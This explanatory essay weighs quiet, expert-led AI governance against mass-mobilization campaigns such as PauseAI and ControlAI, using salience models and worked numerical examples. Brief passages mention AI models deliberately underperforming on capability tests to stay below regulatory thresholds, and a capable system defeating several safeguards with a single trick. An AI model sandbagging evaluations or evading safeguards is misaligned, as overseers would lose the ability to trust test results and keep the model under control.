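# Governing AI Quietly: Expert-Led Rules as an Alternative to Mass Mobilization

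## What governing AI quietly means

AI governance is the body of laws, rules and institutions through which governments control how companies develop, sell and use artificial intelligence. Much of it is quiet, meaning that officials, experts and firms make rules on matters that few voters follow. For example, engineers agree on testing methods in committee, and trade officials decide which computer chips companies may export. The alternative is mass mobilization, which means organizing large numbers of citizens so that politicians gain or lose by how they act on an issue.

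Both approaches have supporters among people who fear that advanced AI could do catastrophic harm. They worry mainly about frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. According to the news site Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?*, for years these advocates mostly took jobs at the developers, in government or at think tanks and argued for caution there. Since about 2023, some have instead tried protests and public campaigns, often to demand a pause, or an enforced halt or limit on training or releasing the most capable models.

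### Salience and opinion

Salience is how much weight people give an issue compared with other issues. Opinion is what they think about it. A model from research on voting makes the difference exact. Wlezien (2003), in *On the Salience of Political Issues*, writes the value that voter i sees in a politician as

Uᵢ = a + B Σⱼ bᵢⱼ |Sᵢⱼ − Qⱼ|ˣ + uᵢ

Here Sᵢⱼ is the voter's opinion, or position, on issue j and Qⱼ is the politician's position, so the term between the bars is the gap between them. B is negative, so the voter likes the politician less as the gap widens. The exponent x allows wide gaps to count more than proportionally, a is a constant, and uᵢ covers everything else that affects the judgment. Salience is bᵢⱼ, the weight the voter puts on the issue, and each voter's weights add up to one.

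Suppose a voter is eight points from her senator on AI rules and two points away on the cost of living, with a weight of 0.02 on AI and 0.4 on living costs. If x is 1, closing the whole AI gap reduces the weighted distance between them by 0.16, while moving half a point toward her on living costs reduces it by 0.2. The senator therefore has almost no reason to act on her opinion about AI, even though she holds it strongly.

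Most Americans want more regulation of AI, but fewer seem to treat it as a top voting issue. Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported 66% support for more regulation in an October poll. In another October poll, described in EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026), 35% counted AI among the most important issues in their vote, compared with 85% for the economy.

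Salience is hard to measure. Alex Kustov and James Dennison, two political scientists writing for Good Authority, note that people who rate issues one at a time can call all of them very important. The question behind the 35% let respondents pick many issues, so it has some of the same weakness and probably overstates how much they care about AI. The most common alternative is to ask for the single most important problem facing the country. Wlezien objects that the answers mix how much people care about an issue with how badly they think things are going. He found that between 1973 and 2000, more Americans named the economy when economic indicators worsened. Answers also depend on what else is going wrong, so a war or a burst of inflation can push AI down the list even if people care about it as much as before. *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* (Saad, 2026) reports an October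 2026 Gallup survey in which the economy, healthcare and the Iran war led voters' priorities.

A low average can also hide a few people who care intensely, a group political scientists call an issue public. Its members vote on their one issue, write to legislators and give money. Kustov and Dennison use issue publics to explain why gun control in the United States can have majority support in polls and still fail in Congress. Mass mobilization therefore requires enough voters who put AI first, organized well enough for politicians to notice, but they don't have to be a majority.

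AI is also more than one issue. A voter may care a great deal about a nearby data center and never have heard of safety testing. In *Seductive Salience*, the policy analyst Anton Leicht expects voters to learn that AI is important without learning much about which risks are real, because politicians and the press will attach it to existing grievances about jobs or big technology companies. Some advocates of mobilization would build on those grievances. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and found that risks to jobs and children showed the most potential to mobilize them and human extinction the least. Public concern about jobs may not turn into support for the rules that people worried about extinction want.

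### Mass salience, elite salience and secrecy

Mass salience is attention among voters, and elite salience is attention among officials, executives and foreign governments. Elite salience can be high while mass salience is low, as it was in the summer of 2025. In June, Trippenbach and colleagues surveyed about 2,000 people in each of five countries and found that respondents ranked AI below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment. In August, according to Transformer, backers including the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's Greg Brockman launched a network of super PACs (American committees that can spend unlimited amounts on elections) with more than $100 million to support candidates friendly to the industry.

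Campaign money is only an indirect sign of what elites care about, but often only indirect signs are available. Epstein and Segal (2000) observe in *Measuring Issue Salience* that nobody can survey US Supreme Court justices about which cases matter to them, and the substitutes scholars use have led to conflicting results.

Low salience is different from secrecy. An American agency that writes a regulation normally has to publish a draft, accept comments from anyone and respond to the significant ones, but hardly anyone outside the affected industry reads this public record. In peace talks, diplomats may keep the drafts secret while millions of people care about the outcome. Quiet governance requires only that few people pay attention, though some of it is also secret.

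Leicht recommends deliberately keeping public attention away from certain AI questions, at least for a time. He suggests that technical experts on both the industry and pro-regulation sides use their political spending to dissuade politicians from raising these questions, to leave room for compromise. This goes well beyond publishing a rule that few people happen to read, and Leicht acknowledges that it raises a democratic objection.

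### The instruments

Four instruments do most of the work in proposals for quiet governance.

Technical standards are documents that set out how to build, test or manage a product. International bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization and national ones such as the US National Institute of Standards and Technology publish them, usually with company engineers helping to draft them. Firms mostly adopt standards by choice, because customers or insurers ask for them or because, under some laws, following them counts as evidence that a firm has met its duties.

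Export controls bar firms from sending listed goods, software or know-how to certain countries or buyers without a license. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security writes the rules for most commercial technology, including advanced AI chips. Firms comply because violations can bring heavy fines, the loss of export rights and prison for those responsible.

Government purchasing rules are the conditions a supplier must meet to win and keep a public contract. Budget offices, procurement agencies and defense ministries issue them. A firm that does not want the business can ignore them.

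Expert agencies are public bodies whose specialist staff test products, grant licenses or investigate firms. The law determines how far they can compel a company. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission can refuse to license a reactor, but the UK AI Security Institute, which hired staff from leading developers to evaluate their models, began its work with the developers' consent.

Some of this is soft law, meaning legally non-binding standards, codes and pledges that governments or firms may follow. Soft law can become binding, as when a purchasing officer writes a voluntary standard into a supplier's contract.

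### Delegated authority and ratification

Agencies can act without much public attention, often because a legislature has already passed a broad law and left them to fill in the rules. This is called delegated authority. In the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, for example, the US Congress gave the executive branch wide power to restrict exports on national security grounds. Officials decide which chips to restrict and can revise the list without another vote in Congress, but a court can strike down a rule that goes beyond the statute.

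When officials make rules without legislation, their successors can undo them the same way. Transformer lists President Biden's executive order of October 2023, which included transparency requirements, among the insiders' successes, but President Trump later rescinded it. Legislation protects rules better, but not completely. The EU's AI Act of 2024 contains requirements that safety advocates had championed, including red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a system misbehave. By late 2025, the EU was preparing to weaken and delay the act.

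Ratification is formal approval of a commitment by a legislature or by voters. In the United States, a treaty needs the consent of two-thirds of the senators present, so 34 opponents in a full chamber can defeat it. Governments can avoid such a vote by making an agreement that their existing powers allow them to carry out, or one that is not legally binding. Either route spares them a public fight but limits what they can promise other countries.

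### The two positions

Leicht favors quiet governance because he thinks rules for the safety of frontier models have to be exact, and a clumsy rule can do more harm than none. For example, heavy-handed limits might lead developers to keep their best models for internal use, where the public has less influence over them. He also thinks that once an issue becomes prominent, politicians fit it into their existing disputes, and policy depends more on public mood than on the merits. He wants industry and policy experts to compromise early, and international cooperation on safety to happen in high-level meetings far from public attention. He makes an exception for large-scale redistribution after job losses, which he says will never pass without public pressure.

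PauseAI, a campaign group organized in more than 15 countries, takes the opposite view. In *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it*, written for the group, da Rui and Fournes imagine a member of the European Parliament who hears an expert's briefing on catastrophic risk, more or less believes it and does nothing. Her voters do not write to her about AI, and acting would mean a fight with a fast-growing industry. A better briefing would not change these incentives. They add that a real member, Saskia Bricmont, agreed with them at a conference in Brussels but asked for more public support. Da Rui and Fournes want a binding treaty that halts the training of the most capable systems, with verification and a permanent body to enforce it, and they think leaders will sign only if it benefits them politically.

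The sharpest disagreement concerns AGI stakes, the claim that AI matching or exceeding humans at most tasks could decide the balance of power or endanger humanity. A campaigner who publicizes this claim to win support for a pause also tells every government that the first country to build such a system may dominate the others. In an interview, Leicht said that fear of an opponent's coming technological superiority has often led to conflict (*The political economy of AI*, Pethokoukis, 2025). *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that President Trump already resists a slowdown because he worries that China would gain an advantage. The worry that publicizing AGI stakes fuels a race is plausible, but it concerns elite salience, meaning how much attention leaders pay to those stakes. Leicht's generalization about rival states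 does not establish that campaigns aimed at voters speed up a race, and leaders who already think this way may have little to learn from a protest.

PauseAI answers that the race is a coordination problem. Da Rui and Fournes argue that some leaders stay in it because they expect a worse outcome if they alone drop out, and that a treaty binding everyone would remove that reason. They add that believing nobody can stop the race helps keep it going.

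The positions are less far apart than the slogans suggest. Da Rui and Fournes leave most of the drafting of policy to expert organizations, and Leicht wants companies to compromise now partly because an angrier public may impose something worse later. They part on these questions:

1. When few voters are watching, do experts decide on the merits, or does industry get its way? The political scientist Pepper Culpepper, who calls such contests quiet politics, finds that organized business usually prevails. The danger is capture, the bending of a regulator or rule toward the interests of those it regulates.
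2. Bank regulators made global rules without a treaty. Could AI regulators do the same?
3. How much of the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty to protect the ozone layer, was the work of experts, and how much did public alarm contribute?
4. Did governments need public pressure to reach nuclear arms agreements?
5. What becomes of quiet rules after a salience shock, an accident or crisis that suddenly turns a little-watched area of regulation into a public issue?
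6. How far do existing powers reach frontier developers, through chip export controls and through standards, voluntary testing and government purchasing?
7. Which safety goals can governments reach without a new law or treaty?
8. Is AI still obscure enough for anyone to govern it quietly, and what have public campaigns achieved so far?

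## The case for quiet, expert-led governance

### Demands that go out of date

Supporters of quiet governance argue first that the rules that would make advanced AI safer keep changing because the technology does. In *A Moving Target*, Leicht uses the EU's AI Act as an example. Its drafters first concentrated on finished products. When developers turned to general-purpose models, the drafters added a compute threshold, a cutoff based on how much calculation goes into training a model. Developers then found that they could also improve a model by letting it reason for longer each time it is used, which the threshold does not measure. The EU had to adjust again through a code of practice.

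A mass movement would struggle to change its demands as AI develops. Leicht argues in *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement* that people join a movement for a broad idea and a few specific demands, and judge its success by those demands. If the leaders change them, members may feel betrayed and the movement may split. If campaigners had organized in 2023 around a pause at the level of GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, their demand would now be unworkable. The campaign for Britain to leave the EU succeeded with a single fixed aim, but its supporters had joined for such different reasons that they did not move on together to another cause.

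Campaigners can change their demands more easily if everyone can see whether they are winning. Road-safety groups can move from seat belts to car design to speed limits because they can count road deaths. Nobody can measure whether the risk of human extinction from AI has fallen, so members of a movement to reduce it have no agreed way to tell whether a change in demands is wise or gives up too much.

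This argument works better against movements than in favor of experts. Specialists had a large part in drafting the AI Act, and the technology still overtook them twice. Leicht wrote in July 2025 that if the US government asked him for a comprehensive AI policy, he would not have a strong answer. Officials can, however, revise a rule quickly where a legislature has delegated the authority. A demand for a complete halt would also go out of date more slowly than a numerical limit, though someone would still have to define which systems it covers.

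Leicht thinks low salience especially suits conditional rules, which take effect only once AI reaches a set level of capability or economic impact. Voters give politicians little credit for a law that does nothing yet, so politicians have more reason to pass one when few voters are watching. But he doubts that the tests these rules need exist. Developers could train a model to do well on them, or have it underperform on purpose to stay below the threshold.

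### Stronger grievances

The arguments about misuse and loss of control are complicated, and Leicht doubts that they can attract enough people for a mass movement. Organizers would also have to recruit people who are angry about jobs, the environment or big technology companies. These grievances are more common and easier to act on, so he expects them to take over the movement whenever its leaders cannot explain what safety requires next.

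An advocate offers a politician the movement's support in return for a particular law. If most members joined because they feared for their jobs, the politician can satisfy them with a different law. In ChinaTalk's August 2026 interview *How AI Becomes a Political Crisis*, Leicht says he thinks voters would want AI out of workplaces if unemployment reached 10%, and a government could arrange that by restricting AI agents while developers kept building stronger models for internal use. That would not help people who fear losing control of those models.

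In *Press Play To Continue*, written a week after Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez proposed a moratorium on building data centers, Leicht applies the same reasoning to an AI pause. He argues that a broad coalition might win a pause in one country, but that people worried about catastrophe have smaller lobbies than their partners and would lose when the coalition traded away details. Politicians would want a win before the next election and would leave an international treaty for later. Money and researchers would then move to a country that had not agreed to stop. He thinks a pause without a treaty would be worse than no pause, unlike in climate policy, where almost any cut in emissions helps.

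*Contra Leicht on AI Pauses*, a rebuttal from a supporter of a pause, objects that this story needs a strange balance of power, in which safety advocates are strong enough to popularize a pause but too weak to influence its terms. It predicts that the US national security establishment would oppose a one-sided halt, and that the president would either veto it or try to negotiate an international one. It also argues that an anti-AI movement is coming anyway, so safety advocates should join and steer it. Leicht replied that he also expects the movement, but that the steering would have to be very exact. The balance he describes is not so strange, since junior partners in coalitions are often in that position. But both sides are guessing about what the president and the national security establishment would do.

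Leicht adds that organizing can damage support that already exists. In July 2025 the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. He thinks senators listened because they believed the opposition was spontaneous, and that they might have dismissed it if funded groups had visibly organized it. He also worries that officials will blame careful experts for the behavior of protesters. He prefers narrow groups that represent a specific constituency, such as Encode, a youth organization that has worked on legislation against child sexual abuse material.

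### What attention does to precise rules

In his 2026 essay on salience, Leicht argues that once many voters care about AI, policy would depend on whether politicians find AI a useful way to talk about their main subject, such as corporate power, and on how voters feel about that subject at the time. Neither has much to do with how dangerous AI is. If unemployment rises for an unrelated reason, voters may blame AI and demand action. That demand may fade when the economy improves, even if the models are growing more dangerous.

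This is worst for rules that need to be precise. Public anger can push through policies that help even if they are only roughly right, but some policies help only if the details are right. For example, if strict release conditions led developers to keep their best models in-house, those models could still be stolen.

Leicht thinks good safety policy needs only "almost technocratic, policymaker-level awareness", and he told ChinaTalk that officials now have it. The hacking abilities of Anthropic's model Mythos alarmed banks, which contacted the US Treasury, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent became closely involved. But this awareness did not produce precise policy either. Jordan Schneider, the interviewer, pointed out that an administration publicly committed to doing nothing about AI had suddenly and dramatically intervened. Leicht thinks the resulting framework focuses too heavily on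 cyberattacks. Giving defenders early access to a model makes sense if they can use the time to repair software, but it would do little against a model that can design new pathogens, because nobody can stockpile vaccines against all of them.

He blames the overreaction on the failure to build expertise beforehand. That is plausible, but it means fear among a few senior officials can distort policy much as fear among voters can. The episode is better evidence for hiring specialists early than for keeping the public out.

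### Which issues need the public

Leicht would keep only some AI questions quiet. He divides policy work into two categories and calls the first "riding the dragon." It covers issues that will draw public attention whatever anyone does, and issues on which nothing will happen without public pressure. It includes large-scale redistribution after job losses, and also blocking bad proposals, because people who agree on nothing else can all vote no. For these issues, he recommends preparing ideas before politicians need them. For instance, a populist who wants to tax AI might accept a general rise in corporate income tax, which Leicht considers better policy than a tax on tokens, the units of text that AI companies charge for.

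He puts frontier safety rules and international treaties in the second category, work that avoids salience. His own program has three steps. Governments would first require transparency, safety reporting and whistleblower protection. They would then build up a closely supervised market of independent auditors. Finally, they would write narrow rules for whatever problems the audits revealed.

*Contra Leicht on AI Pauses* asks what happens if an audit shows that a system is too dangerous to build. Supporters of a pause already believe this, so a plan that leaves the hard rules for last gives them no reason to wait. Leicht's program makes sense if there is time to learn from each step, but he offers no fallback if there isn't.

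The hardest issues need exact rules but cannot get them without public pressure, perhaps because companies are spending heavily to prevent any rules at all. Leicht responds that companies should fear the result of blocking every compromise. They gain a few months without regulation but drive moderate advocates to seek help from populists, who may not mind wrecking the industry. He therefore treats populism as a "forcing function", a threat that should push both sides into an early agreement.

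The threat has to be credible, though. If every advocate followed Leicht's advice and avoided public campaigns, companies would have less to fear, unless voters grew angry on their own. Leicht expects that they will, but his strategy still works better if someone else organizes a movement.

### Working inside government

Leicht mostly explains why attention is harmful. *The invisible side of AI governance* (Charbel-Raphael, 2026) describes what people do instead of seeking it. Charbel-Raphael co-founded CeSIA, the French Center for AI Safety, and has run public campaigns, including an international call for red lines on AI. The people he calls outsiders work through the press, open letters and online video, hoping that policymakers will eventually notice, and can say what they believe about extinction. Insiders speak directly to the official in charge of a subject, choose their words more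 carefully and accept small improvements. He says that 70% of CeSIA's work is private notes and letters, each for a single policymaker.

He describes three ways to handle a meeting, with names of his own:

- The bazooka: the visitor arrives with a prepared message and delivers it, whatever the official happens to need. This can work in a parliament with hundreds of members. In a ministry where three or four people matter and all know each other, one bad meeting can close every door.
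- The useful assistant: the visitor finds out what the official is working on that month and helps with it, even if it has little to do with catastrophic risk. This may mean a short note, an introduction or a phrase from an official document that the official can safely repeat.
- The trusted advisor: weeks or months later, the official has a question closer to the visitor's real concern and calls to ask. The visitor can now speak frankly.

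His focus on the executive branch depends on the country. British prime ministers come from Parliament and members can put pressure on them, so he thinks it reasonable for the campaign group ControlAI to brief dozens of British legislators. In France, the main AI legislation came from the EU. The president's office, the prime minister's office and a few ministries decide most of what remains, including the work of the national AI safety institute, so he would rather convince the two or three people who matter there than a whole parliament. International bodies such as the G7 also consist mainly of executives, and even a good law depends on officials willing to enforce it.

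Most of the results he can cite are changes to documents. When the G7 countries wrote a questionnaire for AI companies under their Hiroshima AI Process, CeSIA helped add questions about protecting whistleblowers and about when a risk becomes unreasonable. A UNESCO group was drafting a report on red lines that covered how people use AI but not how AI systems themselves behave, and CeSIA wrote the missing section. These are real gains for a small organization, but they are not evidence that any developer has changed what it does.

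He concedes that an election can remove an insider's contacts overnight, and that each briefing takes time and reaches one person. He also accepts that press coverage of AI risk may have given insiders much of their access, and that much of CeSIA's strategy will have to wait if the United States refuses to take part through 2028. He counts how often official documents adopt CeSIA's recommendations, but takes seriously an objection from Gabriel Alfour of ControlAI that this measures the wrong thing, because officials adopt language they already find acceptable. A high count may therefore mean that officials have influenced the insider more than the reverse.

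Insiders accept small gains partly because they expect safeguards to add up. If three independent safeguards each miss one dangerous system in five, together they miss only one in 125. But if a capable system can defeat them all with the same trick, they still miss one in five. Charbel-Raphael admits this weakness. He thinks audits, release limits and liability rules fail for different enough reasons to be worth combining, but he is less sure about the technical safeguards they partly depend on.

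### Advertising a prize

Another argument for quiet rules is that officials can justify them without making any claim about what is at stake with AGI. They can defend a reporting rule or a security standard as protection against hackers. Campaigners for a pause can hardly avoid such a claim, because they have to explain why such a drastic step is needed.

An essay on the blog Cold Takes explains how warning people about AI can backfire. The claim that AI will be powerful is easier to understand than the claim that it could escape everyone's control. A listener may absorb only the first claim and decide that the right people must build powerful AI before the wrong people do.

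In *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers*, Landau-Taylor (2025) argues that warnings about AI have already drawn people into building it. Elon Musk and Ilya Sutskever signed an open letter on AI safety at a conference about the risks, and months later they helped found OpenAI. Some of DeepMind's early investors had funded or followed the same warnings. Landau-Taylor expects governments to respond as the entrepreneurs did. In the past hundred years, he writes, whenever the US government became convinced that a new technology was important, it drove research for military purposes.

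But the people in these examples were investors, engineers and officials, and they heard the warnings at conferences and in private circles. The history therefore counts at least as much against insider persuasion as against mass campaigns. An advisor who quietly tells a defense minister that AGI will decide the balance of power is giving a reason to pursue it to someone with the power to do so. The argument supports being careful with that claim in front of any audience.

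Keeping quiet about AGI also has drawbacks. Beall (2025), in *DoD & AGI Preparedness*, recalls that many people worried about AGI once thought it dangerous even to raise the subject in Washington. He blames their silence for leaving officials unaware that AGI might arrive soon. Beall, who worked at the Pentagon, wants a treaty with China but also wants the United States to dominate the military and economic competition, so he both warns about AGI and advertises its strategic value. *Information Hazards in AI Races* presents a formal model in which public knowledge of the competitors' capabilities improves welfare when the race is less decisive. Telling people how capable the models are may therefore help in some races, even if telling them that the winner takes everything does not.

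### When a gamble makes sense

Leicht says raising salience increases variance, the spread between the best and worst outcomes. He acknowledges that people who think disaster is very likely may want to take that chance. The following example uses invented numbers.

Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 20%. Quiet rules are sure to cut it by 2 percentage points. A public campaign has a 10% chance of winning a treaty that cuts it by 15 points, and if the campaign fails, the backlash adds 1 point. On average, the campaign cuts the risk by 0.1 × 15 − 0.9 × 1 = 0.6 points, so the quiet rules are better. More generally, call the sure cut s, the cut from a successful campaign g and the increase from a failed one h. The campaign is the better choice only if its chance of success is above

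(s + h) / (g + h)

In this case that is 3/16, or about 19%.

A pessimist might put the risk at 80% and agree that quiet rules would cut it by 2 points, but think a treaty would cut it by 70. For her, the campaign needs only about a 4% chance of success to match the quiet rules. At 10%, it cuts the risk by 6.1 points on average, about three times as much. A catastrophe either happens or doesn't, so only the average risk matters and she has no reason to like variance for its own sake. She gambles on the campaign because she thinks quiet rules would leave nearly all of the danger in place.

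Leicht's warning about bad pauses can change the pessimist's answer. Suppose only a third of successful campaigns produce the treaty, while the rest produce a halt in one country that raises the risk by 5 points. The average cut in risk then falls to 1.1 points, and even the pessimist should prefer the quiet rules. So the two sides can disagree about how likely disaster is, or only about what a successful movement would achieve.

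The example makes quiet rules look safer than they are, because a new president can cancel them. It also assumes that a country must choose between quiet rules and a public campaign. Trying both would be best if the campaign did not harm the experts' work, so Leicht's claim that protesters damage experts' reputations matters a great deal. High-variance strategies also need not be public. The strategy post *AGI Timelines in Governance* gave a 75% chance that the best strategies would have more variance if AGI came before 2030, but it also leaned toward not publicizing the risk.

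### The democratic objection

Keeping an issue away from voters means deciding it without them, which Leicht says worries him too. But he argues that in a republic, elected representatives may try to solve a problem during their term, and the public then judges the result. He wants the issue to have low salience at least in the run-up to the next presidential election, and is confident that voters will eventually get their say.

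Most legislation works this way, and few people think every technical rule needs a public campaign first. But voters can only judge a record they hear about. Leicht also wants both sides to spend money persuading politicians not to raise the issue, and if that succeeded through an election, voters would not judge the record at all. His reply also applies better to elected representatives than to the appointed advisors Charbel-Raphael tries to reach. Finally, a later election can't correct an irreversible mistake.

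Alrawi (2025), in *Regulating AI without the people*, objects that experts may not know what they are missing. Dutch tax authorities, for example, used an algorithm that wrongly flagged parents for childcare benefit fraud. They ordered a single mother to repay €30,000, and the data protection authority later found that the system had illegally used nationality. Alrawi argues that the people most exposed to such systems had little say in the AI Act, because ordinary citizens could hardly use the official consultations, while industry associations noticeably influenced the text. Charbel-Raphael gives a similar example from the inside, reporting that the EU's AI Office planned to draft its code of practice with industry alone until someone persuaded it to include civil society. Groups whose inclusion depends on this kind of favor can later be excluded with just as little public notice.

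However, the AI Act was the work of elected politicians as well as technocrats. Charbel-Raphael credits the European Parliament with the Act's provisions on general-purpose models. Alrawi's remedy is for governments to hold citizens' assemblies or similar local forums before adopting national AI plans, with particular efforts to include migrants, rural residents and people on low incomes. A few hundred people could study a question closely while most voters paid no attention, so governments could give the public a voice without a mass movement and without first making AI a leading election issue.

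A reader of Charbel-Raphael's essay who works on AI policy in France objected on more practical grounds that nothing corrects invisible work when it is bad. Nobody criticizes a private memo, and its author loses no reputation if the advice turns out to be wrong. Someone who handles a meeting clumsily can also spoil relations with the few officials who matter without other groups ever learning why. And someone who has spent months becoming a trusted advisor has a reason not to say anything unwelcome. Charbel-Raphael acknowledges this last danger, saying that an insider who never states the risks plainly becomes a sycophant.

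The complaint applies more to secrecy than to low public attention. Rival experts can point out errors in a draft rule that an agency has published, but they can't check a private memo to a minister. Insiders could publish some of their advice after a delay so that others could find the mistakes, though officials might then share less information with them.

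## The case for mass mobilization

Supporters of mass mobilization agree that experts should write the rules. But they doubt that governments will adopt strict rules on expert advice alone, because companies strongly oppose such rules and face little opposition from voters.

### The missing link

Da Rui and Fournes build PauseAI's strategy around an imaginary member of the European Parliament who believes a briefing on catastrophic risk and then does nothing. They say a link is missing between what experts tell policymakers and what policymakers gain by acting. To show how a movement would supply that link, they then imagine that for six months before the briefing, many of her constituents have told her that they care about AI and will remember it at the next election. The expert's argument is the same, but she now has an electoral reason to act on it.

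In a comment on the post, a co-founder of PauseAI Australia describes a meeting where a politician's staffer said that no constituent had ever raised AI. The volunteer found this hard to believe, because surveys showed that four in five people worried about AI's harms, but later concluded that worried people rarely contact anyone. In Tasmania, one letter from a volunteer was enough to get the offer of a meeting. A few letters may have a large effect where nobody else is writing, though a meeting doesn't commit a politician to anything.

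Politicians also fear for their reputations. Fournes used to work in finance, where fund managers who lose money along with everyone else keep their clients, but those who lose money alone go broke. A legislator who warns about extinction before any colleague does takes a similar risk. Da Rui and Fournes think a large, respectable movement would make speaking up safer.

Some proponents of mass mobilization draw on the sociologist Charles Tilly's idea that political leaders judge a movement by its worthiness, unity, numbers and commitment. They use it to answer the objection that a flood of clumsy letters would persuade nobody. Trained advocates can make the argument in person, so the letters only have to show that many voters care enough to write.

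Voters alone can't produce a pause, however. Da Rui and Fournes list five conditions for one, and say a movement can mainly supply these three:

- a public mandate visible enough that leaders gain politically by signing a treaty
- enough political will in several major powers to make staying out unattractive
- the ability to turn a sudden event into political action.

They leave the remaining two conditions mostly to credible experts and policy organizations. Elites have to agree that pausing is the responsible course, and a technical and legal framework has to be ready.

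PauseAI seems furthest from creating political will in the major powers. It had no organized presence in Asia in mid-2026, and China's leaders do not face competitive elections. Da Rui and Fournes point out that leading Chinese scientists have signed international warnings about catastrophic risk, and that China added loss of control to the risks in its official AI safety framework in 2025. Both are encouraging for a treaty, but they are evidence of concern among Chinese experts and officials, which developed without a mass movement.

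### Pressure from outside

PauseAI does not expect a movement to do everything. It borrows a scheme from the activist Bill Moyer, who thought that successful movements need people in four roles:

- Citizens understand the problem and make it normal to worry about it. Da Rui and Fournes include science educators and prominent researchers such as Geoffrey Hinton.
- Change agents organize those citizens into groups that politicians can see and count. PauseAI puts itself here.
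- Reformers draft policy and brief officials. The examples are ControlAI and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a California nonprofit that has long warned about superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people.
- Rebels force the issue onto the agenda through defiance.

PauseAI says it holds protests to show how many people care, and it keeps its distance from groups that draw on general anger at AI. Most people would still take its members for rebels because they protest.

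Holly Elmore, who leads a separate organization called PauseAI US, argued in 2023 that people in AI safety were neglecting half of the available methods, since almost all of them worked inside the system. She had come from animal advocacy, where food companies make promises to moderate groups partly because they fear harsher campaigns. She expected public pressure to have a similar effect on AI developers, who might start asking for outside evaluations to improve their image. The comparison is limited because a food company can treat hens better at a modest cost, while a developer that stopped training new models when its competitors did not could lose its business. This is why Elmore wanted the pause to be global.

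She chose a pause as the message because it is short and hard to twist. "Regulate AI" can mean almost anything, including rules that suit the largest companies. A pause would also require developers to show that a system was safe before building it. Advocates would tell politicians what a law should achieve and leave the drafting to others. Calling for a pause partly answers Leicht's complaint that a movement's demands go out of date, because "stop until it is safe" needs less revision than a numerical limit. But someone still has to decide what counts as safe, and members of the movement may disagree.

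Elmore accepted that publicity could make AI safety a partisan issue, but she thought it would become one anyway. If safety advocates kept quiet, she thought, companies and politicians would explain the subject to the public in their own way. She also worried that a pause would become harder to win as people and businesses came to depend on advanced AI.

### Organizing before the crisis

Da Rui and Fournes expect a treaty to become possible suddenly, after a triggering event. They take the phrase "moment of the whirlwind" from Mark and Paul Engler, two writers on protest, who use it for a surge that draws in far more people than a movement's regular members. The opportunity is brief, so a movement can use it only if it already has trained organizers and local groups. PauseAI has built a rapid-response system for such moments and, by mid-2026, had used it once, when Anthropic released Mythos.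 Volunteers said the material helped them explain the news to people they knew.

PauseAI trains organizers who then train others, instead of relying mainly on advertising. Da Rui and Fournes cite the sociologist Doug McAdam's research on Freedom Summer, a dangerous 1964 campaign to register Black voters in Mississippi. Everyone who applied believed in the cause. Those who went had more ties to other participants and more organizing experience than those who withdrew, but the two groups differed much less in the strength of their beliefs. If AI campaigns work the same way, publicity could worry many people but produce few dependable activists.

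How fast this kind of training spreads depends heavily on how many people stay. If each organizer trains r new ones a year and a share q of the total then leaves, the number of organizers grows each year by a factor of

(1 + r)(1 − q)

Suppose there are 100 organizers and each trains two more a year. After two years there are 900 if nobody leaves, but only 225 if half leave each year. These numbers are invented, but the difference between them explains why PauseAI spends so much effort on mentoring and on giving volunteers work of their own.

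The organization is still small. It spent less than $600,000 between its founding in 2023 and mid-2026, under 1% of what the industry's super PAC network started with. About 200 people a month applied to volunteer. Its French chapter had more than 100 paying members and its own paid staff. In Germany, volunteers briefed over 40 members of the Bundestag, and 152 professors signed the chapter's call for red lines on AI.

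A handful of people came to PauseAI's first protest in May 2023, and around 300 marched in London in February 2026. *Extinction Rebellion Targets Downing Street Over AI* (Mills, 2026) reports that a rally on November 21 drew around 1,000, and PauseAI called it its largest to date. That is fast growth, but 1,000 people are still too few to threaten many politicians' seats. Fournes is more than 80% confident that with ten times the resources, PauseAI could build a large and effective movement in under two years. PauseAI has never had nearly that much money, so its record doesn't show whether he is right.

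### Telling legislators directly

ControlAI combines insider and public methods. Under its Direct Institutional Plan, staff contact legislators they have never met, tell them plainly about extinction risk and ask them to take a public position. ControlAI also gives citizens online tools for writing to politicians and journalists.

Gabriel Alfour, who originated the plan, thinks most legislators have never heard of superintelligence or the risk of extinction. Alfour (2026), in *The Spectre haunting the "AI Safety" Community*, says most policy organizations instead act as if legislators had heard the case and needed persuading. They therefore worry about looking respectable and about the Overton window, the range of ideas that people treat as acceptable in politics. For a related reason, he objects to counting how often officials adopt an insider's wording. An organization that tells officials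 something new and unwelcome will seem to be failing by that measure.

ControlAI measures public commitments. Its *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* describes the organization's first 140 introductory briefings in the UK. Legislators attended 126 of them, and only staff attended the other 14. About 42% of the briefings involved members of the House of Commons, 35% members of the House of Lords, and the rest members of the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. The aim was to create common knowledge, so that legislators know about the risk and also know that their colleagues know.

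Suppose that among 100 worried legislators, one will speak out regardless, another will speak once one colleague has, another once two have, and so on. Eventually all 100 speak. But if the legislator who was waiting for one colleague decides to wait for two, only the first speaks. A public list of names could start such a chain or restart one that has stalled. Because one person's decision can change the outcome this much, it is hard to predict from private opinions whether a campaign will succeed.

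Andrea (2026), in *ControlAI's 2025 Impact Report*, says the organization had briefed 279 lawmakers and more than 90 US congressional offices by March 2026, and that its work led to a series of hearings in the Canadian Parliament. According to *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?*, by May 5 it reported signatures from 125 UK legislators across the parties on a statement that calls superintelligence an extinction risk and a threat to national security, and asks for binding regulation of the most powerful systems. The campaign also led to two debates in the House of Lords.

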